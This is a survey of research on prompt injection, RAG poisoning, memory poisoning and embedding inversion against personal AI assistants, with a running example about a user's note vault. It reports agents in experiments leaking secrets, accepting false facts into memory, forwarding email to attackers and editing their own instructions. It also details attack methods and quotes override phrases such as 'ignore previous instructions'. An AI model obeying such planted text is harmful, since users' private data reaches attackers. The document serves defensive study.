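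The count also depends on what the auditor treats as malicious. A skill that downloads a known infostealer is easy to classify. A skill with instructions to copy each new note to an outside server is harder, because it might be a backup tool. Counting only known malware misses some thefts, while counting every skill that sends data out includes legitimate ones. With either approach, the auditor will miss a skill that fetches harmful instructions from its author's server after the audit.

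A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved documents could still obey a malicious skill, because the user installed the skill for the model to follow and therefore appears to have approved its instructions.

### Planted instructions on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for planted instructions at 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then excluded, in a partly manual process, tutorials and articles that only quoted such phrases. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Further cases from two services that search internet-connected computers brought the total to 15,387.

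The table gives their apparent purposes. A host is roughly a website, and the rows overlap because one instruction can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Reply with random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal details | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse this profile |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a particular word in the reply |
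| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promoting a site, product or person | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
| Obtaining data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Only 13 of the instructions, fewer than one in a thousand, sought data. Nine asked for the system prompt and four for other secrets, and their likely targets were mostly customer-support agents. The first row includes 157 attempts to make an agent run commands, some of which would have deleted files or databases. In most of the rest, site owners were trying to annoy or deter the programs that collect their pages.

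Instructions of this kind could enter Ruth's vault when she clips a page. But 7,887 of them were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that a clipping tool would not normally copy. Others were in the page itself, hidden by its styling. A tool that converts the page to plain text can remove the styling and keep the instruction, which then looks like any other sentence. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the instructions, the models followed them in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with the original HTML. Part of that gap may come from long HTML pages that some models could not process.

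Google also searched Common Crawl for common phrases and published its findings in April 2026. Its Gemini model classified the intent of each match, and people then checked the results. Most were pranks, advertising, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. Google found a few attempts to steal data, but they were crude, and the example it published appeared to be a site owner's experiment. It saw little sign that attackers had adopted the methods researchers published in 2025.

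Google's count of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Its researchers expect attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more capable.

Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, found a more hostile mix in its own monitoring data. Instructions to produce irrelevant output made up 28.6% of cases, and instructions to destroy data made up 14.2%. These shares don't show whether any agent followed the instructions. Several of Unit 42's dozen examples look more like jokes than serious crimes, including a hidden comment telling the reader to delete its database. A demand for $5,000 through PayPal appeared on sites called "perceptivepumpkin" and "shiftypumpkin". The only example classed as leaking sensitive information was a visible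 copyright notice on a personal website that asked for a company's contact data.

Unit 42 also found a clearly criminal case. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-checking system.

Other companies have found attempts at fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two live campaigns described by the security company Zscaler. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers also pushed their pages up the search rankings to make agents more likely to find them. The magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint found ten live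 payloads, whose aims included financial fraud and the theft of API keys.

Companies have also tried to plant preferences in assistants' memory. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prewritten prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If Ruth clicked such a button on a recruitment site, her assistant might favour that site when she asked about salaries much later.

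Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, and free software makes the buttons easy to add. The request arrives as the user's own message, so a defence that checks only retrieved documents would miss it. Microsoft counted attempts but did not establish how many memories had changed. It says the success of such links varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot.

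Searches for known phrases work best on clumsy attacks. They might have missed the EchoLeak email, which was worded as an ordinary request to a person. Paul's coffee-shop site showed its planted text only to Claude, so a crawler would have saved a harmless page. Crawlers also cannot read private emails, shared notes or the recruiter's PDF, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. The low number of theft attempts on public pages is therefore reassuring about ordinary browsing, but it is much weaker evidence about files that strangers send to a chosen victim.

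### Users' habits

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) estimates how often users create the conditions for an attack. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a conversational agent such as ChatGPT at least weekly. The analysis covers 906 of these regular users, 601 of whom used them at work and 763 in their leisure time.

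At work, 39.3% of users had given an agent content they did not create, and 23.6% had connected it to another program, such as a calendar or email client. In leisure time, the figures were 34.9% and 15.6%. The share who had done both was 12.0% at work and 8.3% in leisure time. This combination could let a stranger's document influence an agent with access to private data.

If the two habits were unrelated, the expected overlap at work would be 9.3% (0.393 × 0.236). The actual overlap is higher because about half of the people who had connected a program had also shared outside content. These users had the most to lose, and they were somewhat more likely than others to give the assistant text written by strangers.

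Many respondents also shared private information without removing identifying details. At work, 18.8% said they never edited sensitive information out of what they typed, and 25.8% said the same about their leisure time. Over 92% said they never shared passwords, bank details or passport numbers at work.

These figures depend on people's memory and honesty. Some users may not realise that they are sharing sensitive information, or that a search engine or office program contains an AI agent. The survey also predates OpenClaw. An assistant that searches the web reads strangers' text even if its user never uploads any. But most content that users did not create is harmless, so the 12.0% measures opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks.

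Grosse and Ebert asked whether users had connected a program, which is usually a single decision, but not how users respond when an assistant requests permission for each action. Approval rates alone would be hard to interpret. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves everything without reading is right 99.9% of the time, and their record would look almost identical to a careful user's. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to include some requests that users should refuse, or measure whether users read the details before approving.

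### Confirmed thefts

None of these scans, audits, crawls or surveys includes a confirmed theft from a personal note index through prompt injection. The REF6598 attackers used an Obsidian vault against real targets, but they did not mislead an AI assistant to do so.

This absence of observed thefts would be stronger evidence if researchers had monitored a known group of users. For example, if they had monitored 1,000 assistants for a year with a method that never missed a theft, and found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about three users in 1,000 suffer a theft each year. The scans and crawls cover far more computers and pages, but they do not support a similar estimate because nobody checked whether private notes had been stolen.

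When an attacker steals data through an image address, the clearest record is in the log of the receiving server, which belongs to the attacker. The victim's saved OpenClaw transcripts might also contain an address that includes a line from the diary, but someone would need a reason to search them.

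## Experiments on poisoning and leakage in the index and memory

Researchers have no confirmed thefts to count, so they have to estimate success rates from experiments. Most of these experiments test poisoning, which means adding false passages to a collection of documents. Researchers then count how often an assistant gives the answer they chose. Other experiments measure how often an assistant reveals a secret when nobody has planted anything, or how much of a text someone can rebuild from its embedding.

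### Two conditions for a poisoned passage

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions for a planted passage. Under the retrieval condition, the search must return the passage for the attacker's target question. Under the generation condition, the passage must lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the input. These conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question matches it very well but contains no answer, while a persuasive false claim may resemble the question too little for the search to return it.

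The retrieval condition usually depends on the cosine between the question's embedding and the passage's. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns pay and one for how much it concerns Ruth's own circumstances. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.) Ruth's question about what to settle before answering the recruiter has the embedding (4, 3), with length √(4² + 3²) = 5. A diary entry about her savings has the embedding (3, 4), also with length 5. The cosine between them is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The assistant ranks the other passages using the same calculation.

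| Passage | Embedding | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passage in the recruiter's PDF | (15, 8) | 84/85 = 0.988 |
| Colleague's salary note | (12, 5) | 63/65 = 0.969 |
| Diary entry about savings | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.960 |
| Clipped page on negotiation | (1, 0) | 4/5 = 0.800 |

An assistant that retrieves two passages would have found the salary note and the diary entry before the PDF arrived. Now the planted passage ranks first and the diary entry third. The diary is unchanged, but the model no longer receives that entry and may advise Ruth without considering her savings.

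The cosine depends only on an embedding's direction, so a passage at (30, 16) would score the same as one at (15, 8). Some search systems instead use the dot product, which doesn't divide by length, so the first passage would score twice as high as the second. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found dot-product searches particularly vulnerable because attackers have more ways to raise a passage's score. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering from retrieved text. The choice made little difference to Zou and colleagues' simplest attack, which succeeded 97% of the time with the dot product and 99% with the cosine.

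### Five planted passages among millions

Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two parts. To meet the generation condition, they had a language model write about 30 words supporting a wrong answer, and checked that a model given only those words would repeat the answer. To meet the retrieval condition, they put the target question in front of those words. An attacker can do this without knowing which embedding model the assistant uses, because any reasonable one will rate a question as similar to itself.

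PoisonedRAG tested a poisoning attack on three public collections of passages, with 100 short factual questions for each. The attacker planted five passages for every question, and the assistant retrieved the five best matches. In a collection of 2,681,468 genuine passages, an assistant that used Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attack succeeded on 99% and 91% of the questions in the other two collections, which were larger.

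Attacks that met only one condition did much worse. Planting the question alone filled all five places in the search results but produced the attacker's chosen answer only 3% of the time. Text optimised only to steer the model was never retrieved, and that attack succeeded 2% of the time. The false passages without the question in front took 48% of the places and succeeded 69% of the time, since they were still about the right subject.

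The test favoured the attacker by planting five passages when the assistant retrieved only five. Of the retrieved passages, 96% were planted, so the model rarely received a genuine passage that contradicted them. Success fell when the assistant retrieved more than five passages. It was also lower, between 52% and 72%, against an agent that chose its own searches. The 97% success rate is therefore good evidence that planted text can be retrieved from among millions of passages, but weaker evidence that a model will use one false passage when it also receives a true one.

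### One planted passage

The recruiter may get only one document into Ruth's vault, so tests with a single planted passage per question are closer to her situation. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced an early attack of this kind, CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as out of date. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) elaborated on this idea. Its planted passages describe invented events that supposedly changed the answer and name institutions that supposedly confirmed the new one.

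Lu and colleagues put 100 such passages, one for each question, into each of three small collections. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

| Collection | Genuine passages | Planted share of the index | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | About 45% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 33% | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 1% | 61–63% |

With only one passage per question, the earlier PoisonedRAG attack succeeded between 22% and 46% of the time.

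No ordinary vault is 45% planted text, so the third collection is the most informative. In that collection, the search returned a planted passage for only 66% of the questions, and the attack cannot work without one. The attack's success rate was close to 66%, which suggests that most failures happened in the search rather than in the model. However, the 66% includes passages planted for other questions, so the highest possible success rate may have been lower.

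These figures come from single runs. With the same model and embedding method, the attack success rate on Natural Questions was 88% in one experiment and 71% in another. That gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack in any of the main comparisons, so it is less certain how the attacks rank than that they generally succeed.

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted a passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and explains why it is supposedly wrong. Earlier attackers had mostly avoided stating the correct answer, in case it reminded the model of what it already knew. The researchers compared DenialRAG with four other attacks on eight models from four vendors. It was the most successful against Mistral-7B on all three sets of questions, but other attacks did better against some models. A developer who tests an assistant against one published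 attack may therefore learn little about how well it resists others.

### From public collections to a vault

These experiments mostly used encyclopedia articles and web pages, while Ruth has a few thousand notes of her own. Of these differences, size probably matters least. The search compares each passage with the question separately, so millions of other passages do little to hide a planted one unless some of them match the question better. In a test from *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) based on 21 million Wikipedia passages, planted text made up only 0.016% of the collection but still reached the top ten results 74.2% of the time. One planted note among 3,000 would be about twice that share.

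Competition from genuine passages matters more. Zhang and colleagues added extra correct passages to the public collections and repeated the attacks. The success rate of PoisonedRAG's simpler version fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA. A version of CorruptRAG with text reworded by a language model held up best, but its success rate still fell from 88% to 50% and from 99% to 47% on the same datasets. Wikipedia may state a fact in dozens of articles, but Ruth has only one note on salary bands, so a planted passage about pay has little to compete with.

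A model can also check a public fact against what it learned in training. It may reject the claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, an example from Zou and colleagues, but it never learned what Ruth's colleague earns or when the recruiter's offer expires. The model's knowledge therefore protects Ruth less than it did the users simulated in the experiments. Ruth herself would notice a false statement about her savings, but probably not one about what other employers pay.

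Ruth is safer when the attacker doesn't know her question or her files. In most of these tests, the attacker knew the exact question, but the recruiter can't know how Ruth will word her request. *Confundo* (2026) found that even slight rephrasing could halve an attack's effectiveness. In a preliminary study of 156,000 documents from a network security company, *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that attacks written for a different collection never succeeded. But attacks adapted to the company's documents always reached first or second place in the search results.

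The same paper found that a search combining keywords with embeddings, as OpenClaw's can, was harder to manipulate. Attacks designed against both parts succeeded 20% to 44% of the time. Combining the two helps most against text that relies on an unusual embedding to match a question. It should help less against the recruiter's PDF, which is a genuine document about the job and shares both meaning and vocabulary with Ruth's question.

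The retrieval results therefore apply fairly well to a stranger who can guess the subject of a future question, as recruiters, landlords and salespeople often can, but poorly to one who wants to influence answers about Ruth's private life in general. The percentages themselves don't apply, because they also depend on the model, the number of passages retrieved and the type of question. Most of the tests used questions with one short answer, whereas Ruth asked for advice.

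### Defences against poisoned passages

Zou and colleagues tried rewording the question before the search, so that a planted copy of the original question would match less well. The attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. They also tried to detect planted passages by their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. This failed because a language model had written the false passages, which were as fluent as the genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences and found that those designed to detect planted text had little effect on most attacks. Defences that combined several methods did better but gave only partial protection.

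Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences, and each left some attacks working. Several of the methods would also fit a vault badly:

- RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each group and takes a vote. If Ruth has one genuine note on a subject and one planted passage, the vote is a tie.
- TrustRAG removes passages that conflict with the other results or with what the model already knows. A true note about an unusual salary could look more suspicious than a false one about an ordinary salary.
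- AstuteRAG asks the model to reconcile the passages with its own knowledge, but the model has no knowledge of Ruth's private affairs.

Defences can also make an assistant much less useful or much slower. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that TrustRAG reduced attack success but made the assistant substantially worse at questions it could answer only from retrieved text, as is the case for most questions about private notes. Qian combined defences in the search with defences in the model and reduced attack success to 25.6%, but answers took six times as long.

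Attack success rates can overstate how often an attack works. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. By that rule, "the deadline is tonight in the PDF but Friday in the recruiter's email" would count as a success for an attacker whose answer was "tonight". Zou and colleagues used the same rule but also checked responses by hand, which lowered one GPT-4 success rate from 97% to 92%.

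A defence may also do damage that a low rate does not show. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) therefore compares matched answers to each question to see whether a defence has introduced new errors or changed answers when there is no attack. It also tests planted passages that work only when combined with genuine evidence. For example, the PDF might state that published salary bands include a bonus that Ruth should subtract. That sentence contains no false salary for a filter to find, but together with the colleague's note it leads to a false answer.

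### Leaks without planted text

An assistant can reveal private notes even when every passage in the index is genuine. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 simulated people and 31,972 invented documents, including emails, group chats, purchase histories and conversations with AI systems. Each person had an average of 666 documents, about as many as in a small vault. Each secret came with a list of people allowed to know it.

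The assistant replied to other people on the user's behalf. A second model, the prober, talked to it for up to ten rounds. In the indirect conversations, the prober never asked for the secret but led the conversation towards related subjects. If the secret was an 80s-themed surprise party for Alex, the prober might begin with 80s music and then mention Alex. The researchers ran the test once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told the assistant to protect the user's secrets. The table gives the averages for five models in the indirect conversations.

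| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Privacy-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the assistant revealed the secret to someone who should not know it | 15.28% | 4.80% |
| Turns in which the search returned a secret document during such a conversation | 61.79% | 60.72% |
| Conversations in which the assistant withheld the secret from someone allowed to know it | 34.65% | 25.99% |

The prompt greatly reduced leaks but hardly affected retrieval. It can tell the model not to reveal a document, but the search has already found that document by the time the model reads it. The first two rows use different units, so their ratio is not the share of retrieved secrets that leaked.

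Averages also hide large differences between models, so a developer can't assume that the same sentence in a prompt will protect users of every model. In the indirect conversations, the privacy-aware prompt cut leaks from 13.93% to 0.49% with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but only from 14.19% to 11.71% with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. When the prober asked for secrets directly, the prompt raised Kimi K2's leakage from 14.58% to 18.13%. The prompt also made GPT-5 Nano withhold secrets more often from people who were allowed to know them.

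Such a leak can happen without a planted instruction. The search selects passages by subject, and a secret is often on the same subject as an innocent request. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give the example of a user who has told a coworker about plans to resign, then asks the assistant to draft an email to a manager about future goals. The resignation is highly relevant to the user's goals, so the search returns it, and the model may put it in the email. The same could happen to Ruth if she asked for help with her annual review, even if she had removed every untrusted document from her vault.

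However, the prober knew its target and steered towards it, so the 15.28% does not measure how often such leaks happen by accident in ordinary conversation. On the other hand, the researchers counted only complete disclosures. A hint that Ruth "may not be here next year" would not have counted, though her manager would understand it.

### Rebuilding text from embeddings

An index can leak private notes even without an assistant. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that a method called embedding inversion can reconstruct a passage from its embedding. It is therefore a mistake to treat embeddings as less sensitive than the notes, as a developer may do because they look like meaningless lists of numbers.

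An attacker can reconstruct text from a stolen embedding by repeatedly correcting a guess. A trained model makes the first guess from the stolen embedding. The attacker then computes the guess's embedding. A second trained model receives the guess and both embeddings, and revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the stolen one. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the embeddings nearly match.

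In the two-number example, suppose the stolen embedding is the diary entry's, (3, 4). A guessed text with the embedding (12, 5) has a cosine of 56/65 = 0.86 with it. A revised guess with the embedding (5, 12) has a cosine of 63/65 = 0.97, so it is closer. A close match would reveal little here, because countless unrelated texts would share a direction if embeddings had only two numbers. When embeddings have hundreds of numbers, texts that match closely tend to have much the same content and often the same words.

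Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings, and recovered people's full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Exact recovery is harder for longer texts, and OpenClaw's passages of about 400 tokens are much longer than those in the main test. But an intruder would need to recover only Ruth's name and the word "epilepsy" from her diary to connect her with the condition.

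The original method required a separately trained inverter for each embedding model and many queries to that model. Two papers from 2025 relaxed these requirements. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, by Collin Zhang, Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov, presents a method that recovers the main content of a text without training a new inverter for each embedding model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, by Rishi Jha and colleagues, shows how to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without needing any text that both models have embedded. The translated embeddings were accurate enough to reveal some of the sensitive information in the documents, so keeping the name of the embedding model secret is a weak defence.

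An intruder who has the embedding model may not need inversion either. The intruder can embed the phrase "diagnosed with epilepsy" and check whether anything in Ruth's index is unusually close to it. A match might come from an article she saved rather than a record of her own diagnosis, but more specific queries could narrow the possibilities.

These results matter for products that leave the notes' text out of the index, such as the Obsidian plugin Vault Intelligence. If Ruth syncs such an index between her laptop and phone, whoever runs the sync service doesn't receive the text of her diary but may be able to reconstruct parts of it from the embeddings. File names stored with the embeddings would make this easier. Leaving out the text still helps, because a thief who copies the index has to do more work and may recover only fragments. To keep the contents from the sync service altogether,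 the program has to encrypt the embeddings with a key stored only on Ruth's devices.

### Memory files and lost warnings

Unlike the rest of the index, an assistant's memory file is written by the assistant itself. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) note in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that long-term memory lets an agent recall relevant details without keeping every past conversation in its input. The agent selects and condenses what it stores, and a summary may keep a stranger's claim but omit that it came from a stranger.

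An attacker can plant instructions in an assistant's memory long before they cause harm. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrated that indirect prompt injection could silently put malicious instructions into the long-term memory of an agent built with Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues (2026) study an attack in which a single email or other untrusted item plants text that has no effect until the user discusses a sensitive subject, and then causes a leak. If the recruiter's PDF had planted such text, Ruth could delete the PDF and the assistant could still leak her diagnosis months later, when she discussed her health.

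In these attacks, the model accepts the planted text when it first reads it. *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (Walsh, August 2026) describes an attack that worked even though the model had rejected it at first. Walsh, who works at the security company IronCore Labs, set up OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to summarise a user's new emails every hour. He then used many published techniques to write emails that asked for the user's private messages. The direct attacks all failed. OpenClaw marked the emails as untrusted, and the model often warned the user that they looked like an attack.

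But the model had been recording claims and tasks from the rejected emails in OpenClaw's daily memory files. These entries had neither OpenClaw's markers nor the model's own warnings, so suspicious requests appeared as ordinary notes.

Walsh then used this to establish a false fact. Over several days, he sent emails claiming that the attacker's address also belonged to the user. He rarely needed more than four messages to establish a claim. OpenClaw has an optional process that periodically moves recurring facts from the daily files to a long-term memory file, which the model reads in every session. The model wrote the false claim into the long-term file itself, without waiting for that process. It also added the claim to a file about the user, though Walsh had never mentioned that file.

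After that, Walsh no longer had to trick the model. He sent instructions from the attacker's address, and the assistant treated them as the user's. It changed its own instructions to leave the attacker's emails out of the hourly summaries, and changed the script that fetched emails so that it forwarded all the others to the attacker. Zenity's researchers had also made lasting changes to OpenClaw's files, but only after a document had given them control, whereas Walsh gained control through the memory files.

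Walsh reports many attempts on one setup, so his result doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. He also used OpenClaw's logs to find out why some commands failed, which a real attacker could not have done. The user received warnings about the early emails and might have acted on them, but Walsh points out that deleting a suspicious email feels like enough, even though it would not have removed the entries from memory. His claim that the attack should work on other major agents is plausible for those that save memories in the background, but he tested only OpenClaw. He mentions no fix in the post.

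Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the problem more systematically in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. They identified four channels through which text can enter an agent's memory and nine weaknesses that make those channels exploitable. The weaknesses lie in the design of the system prompt and the agent's software as well as in the model, so a model better at spotting attacks would remove only some of them. For example, GPT-5.4 spotted many of Walsh's emails, but the program discarded its judgement.

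Developers could preserve provenance by carrying the untrusted label over from an email to every summary of it. Walsh also recommends that they ask the user to approve each new memory, since Ruth, for example, would know at once whether an address was hers. He suggests that people who already use such an assistant regularly review the memory files with a tool that shows what has changed, and make as many files as possible read-only to the agent. Cleaning the memory after his attack would not have been enough, because the altered script would have kept forwarding the user's email.

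## Experiments on how often models obey planted text

Some experiments test whether a model carries out an instruction planted in something it reads, whereas poisoning experiments test whether a false passage changes its answer. The tester gives an assistant a harmless task, such as summarising a web page, and hides an instruction in the page. The instruction has a goal that a program can check, such as sending an invented secret to a particular address. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the goal. Some testers also run the task with a clean page to rule out leaks that the instruction didn't cause.

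How often models obey planted text depends on the model, the task, the attacker's goal, the wording and the number of attempts. Published rates for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, range from zero to 78.6%.

### Personal data in a simulated bank

AgentDojo, a test framework from 2024, gives agents simulated email, chat, travel and banking tools. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) used AgentDojo's banking tasks to test whether an agent would give away data it came across while working. As the agent carried out a customer's request, it encountered planted instructions to email some of the customer's details to an attacker.

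Across 16 tasks, the attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average for most of the six models, and 40% for Meta's Llama 4. Success rates varied greatly with what the attacker asked for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of the attempts that did not mention a password. When the planted text asked for a password alone, only Llama 4 ever complied. Asking for a password together with other details worked more often, largely because the researchers counted a leak of any detail as a success, and models often disclosed the other details but not the password.

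These models had apparently learned that passwords are secret. Ruth's diagnosis is just as private, but her diary records it in an ordinary sentence, so there is less reason to expect models to treat it with the same caution.

The researchers then tested GPT-4o on 48 tasks and found that attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average. Tasks that involved looking up account information were more vulnerable than payments. This is worrying for a notes assistant, which mostly looks things up. Repeating the user's request after each tool call had stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks, but some attacks succeeded on the larger set. In a separate comparison, knowing the names of the user and the model raised an attacker's success rate from 12.7% to 16.8%. The recruiter knows Ruth's name and could guess the model. All the models are now outdated, so these comparisons are more useful than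 the rates.

### Private documents and a web page

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested an agent closer to Ruth's assistant, which could search a company's private documents and fetch web pages. A user asked it to summarise a blog post that contained white text on a white background. The hidden text told the agent to find a secret in the private documents and send it out with the same tool that had fetched the page, by putting the secret in the address of another web request.

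Rall and colleagues tested 89 attack texts, each in 12 versions, on more than two dozen models with no added defences, making 1,068 attempts per model. The attacks succeeded 72.4% of the time against xAI's Grok 4, 28.3% against a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and 10.1% against Llama 4 Maverick. None succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5 nano. The researchers found no clear relation between a model's size and how often attacks succeeded. They attribute the low rates for OpenAI's models to the company training them to rank instructions by source. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

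A low rate can also have less reassuring causes. The attack requires a model to search, build an address and make a request in the right order, and a weak model may fail at these steps without recognising the attack. Several of the most effective texts had been public since 2023, so developers could have trained their models against them. Disguising the text, for instance by encoding it or replacing words with emoji, mostly made the attack less successful because the models had trouble following the disguised instructions.

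### Planted documents in OpenClaw

Niu, Qu and colleagues ran the real OpenClaw program with invented credentials and a simulated version of Google's office services (*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, 2026). Of their 406 tasks, 100 involve an instruction planted in a file, email or document that the user asked the agent to read. In some, the document says that a proposal was rejected, and the planted instruction is meant to make the agent report that it was accepted. Other planted instructions are meant to change the agent's action, a detail of that action or the outcome of a condition, or to add a step that leaks credentials.

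The researchers repeated the tasks on two variants of OpenClaw. NemoClaw runs tools in a process separate from the rest of the program, and SeClaw adds many more defences. The table gives the attack success rate for the 100 tasks.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 65% | 63% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 62% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 49% | 71% |
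| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 17% | 23% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than the others. Its rate was 17%, and because there were only 100 tasks, its true rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 26%, but even 26% is well below the other models' rates on OpenClaw. SeClaw roughly halved the rates of the two GPT models and raised those of both Gemini models. Niu and colleagues suggest that SeClaw's tools have required fields, which some models fill with real credentials they would otherwise have left out. That explanation would account for leaked credentials better than reversed decisions, and four of the five kinds of task in this test don't involve credentials.

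Malicious skills succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 54% of tasks on OpenClaw, while attacks on its memory and settings succeeded in only 10%. On NemoClaw, the model ran a harmful script from a skill in 8 of 20 tasks in which GPT-5.4 declined. The user had asked for the script, so a model that followed its user's instructions more faithfully was at a disadvantage.

### Instructions that look like part of the job

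Most of these attacks are worded in ways that make them easy to recognise, and Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how much that matters in *The Framing Gap*. They gave an agent an invented secret, told it to send the secret only to one trusted site, and had it summarise a web page. The tools recorded what the agent tried to send but sent nothing. They tried ten types of blunt instruction on GPT-4o, including hidden text, fake policies and false urgency, and all 200 attempts failed.

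The researchers then changed only the presentation. Some pages described the secret as a technical value needed for a complete summary, and others gave the attacker's site a name resembling the trusted site's. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 64 of 160 attempts, or 40%. In another run of the same experiment, it leaked the secret in 51 of 160 attempts, or 31.9%.

Removing the order to keep the secret confidential raised the attack's success rate only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference no larger than the one between the two identical runs. If the attack had worked by overriding that order, removing it should have raised the rate much more. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model mistook the planted step for part of its task. A stricter order, which forbade passing on the secret in any form, stopped all 120 attempts. With an order that listed the forbidden behaviours but left out the general clause,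 the rate was 48.8%.

Small changes in wording greatly affected how often the attack succeeded. Five paraphrases of one successful page had success rates between 0% and 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker needs only one success, and trying three of the five at random would produce one about 96% of the time. The recruiter could look for a wording that works on his own copy of an assistant before sending Ruth anything.

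Finding a new pretext was harder. The researchers wrote 13 from scratch, and all 130 attempts using them failed. When they inserted four similar ideas into a page that already worked, 10 of 40 attempts succeeded. A working page is therefore valuable to other attackers, who can adapt it without understanding why it works.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may resist these pages. The ChatGPT product resisted them in all 48 valid trials, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. Rahman and Kim could not tell whether ChatGPT used a different model, a filter or a stricter prompt. They tested only whether the secret appeared in the reply, which is probably the easiest leak to block.

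### Training a model to ignore planted text

Some research groups have trained models to resist injection. SecAlign uses pairs of responses, one that obeys a planted instruction and one that ignores it, and trains the model to prefer the second. StruQ trains a model to take instructions through one channel and data through another. Jatmo trains a model for a single task and leaves it little ability to do anything else, so it would not suit an assistant that has to handle whatever its user asks. According to the summary by Alizadeh and colleagues, SecAlign reduced attack success rates to near zero in its developers' tests, while StruQ reduced them to below 2% and Jatmo to below 0.5%.

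Rahman and Kim tested a tool-using agent running on Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign applied. To confirm that the defense worked as intended, they first tried a standard injection, which succeeded in all 20 attempts on the ordinary model and in none on the SecAlign version. When the instructions were disguised as part of the task, however, the SecAlign version leaked the secret 32.5% of the time. The ordinary model leaked it 21.2% of the time, or 38.8% when the page arrived in a separate data channel. The test shows that SecAlign left a large gap in protection, but each figure comes from one run, so it does not establish that SecAlign made leaks more likely.

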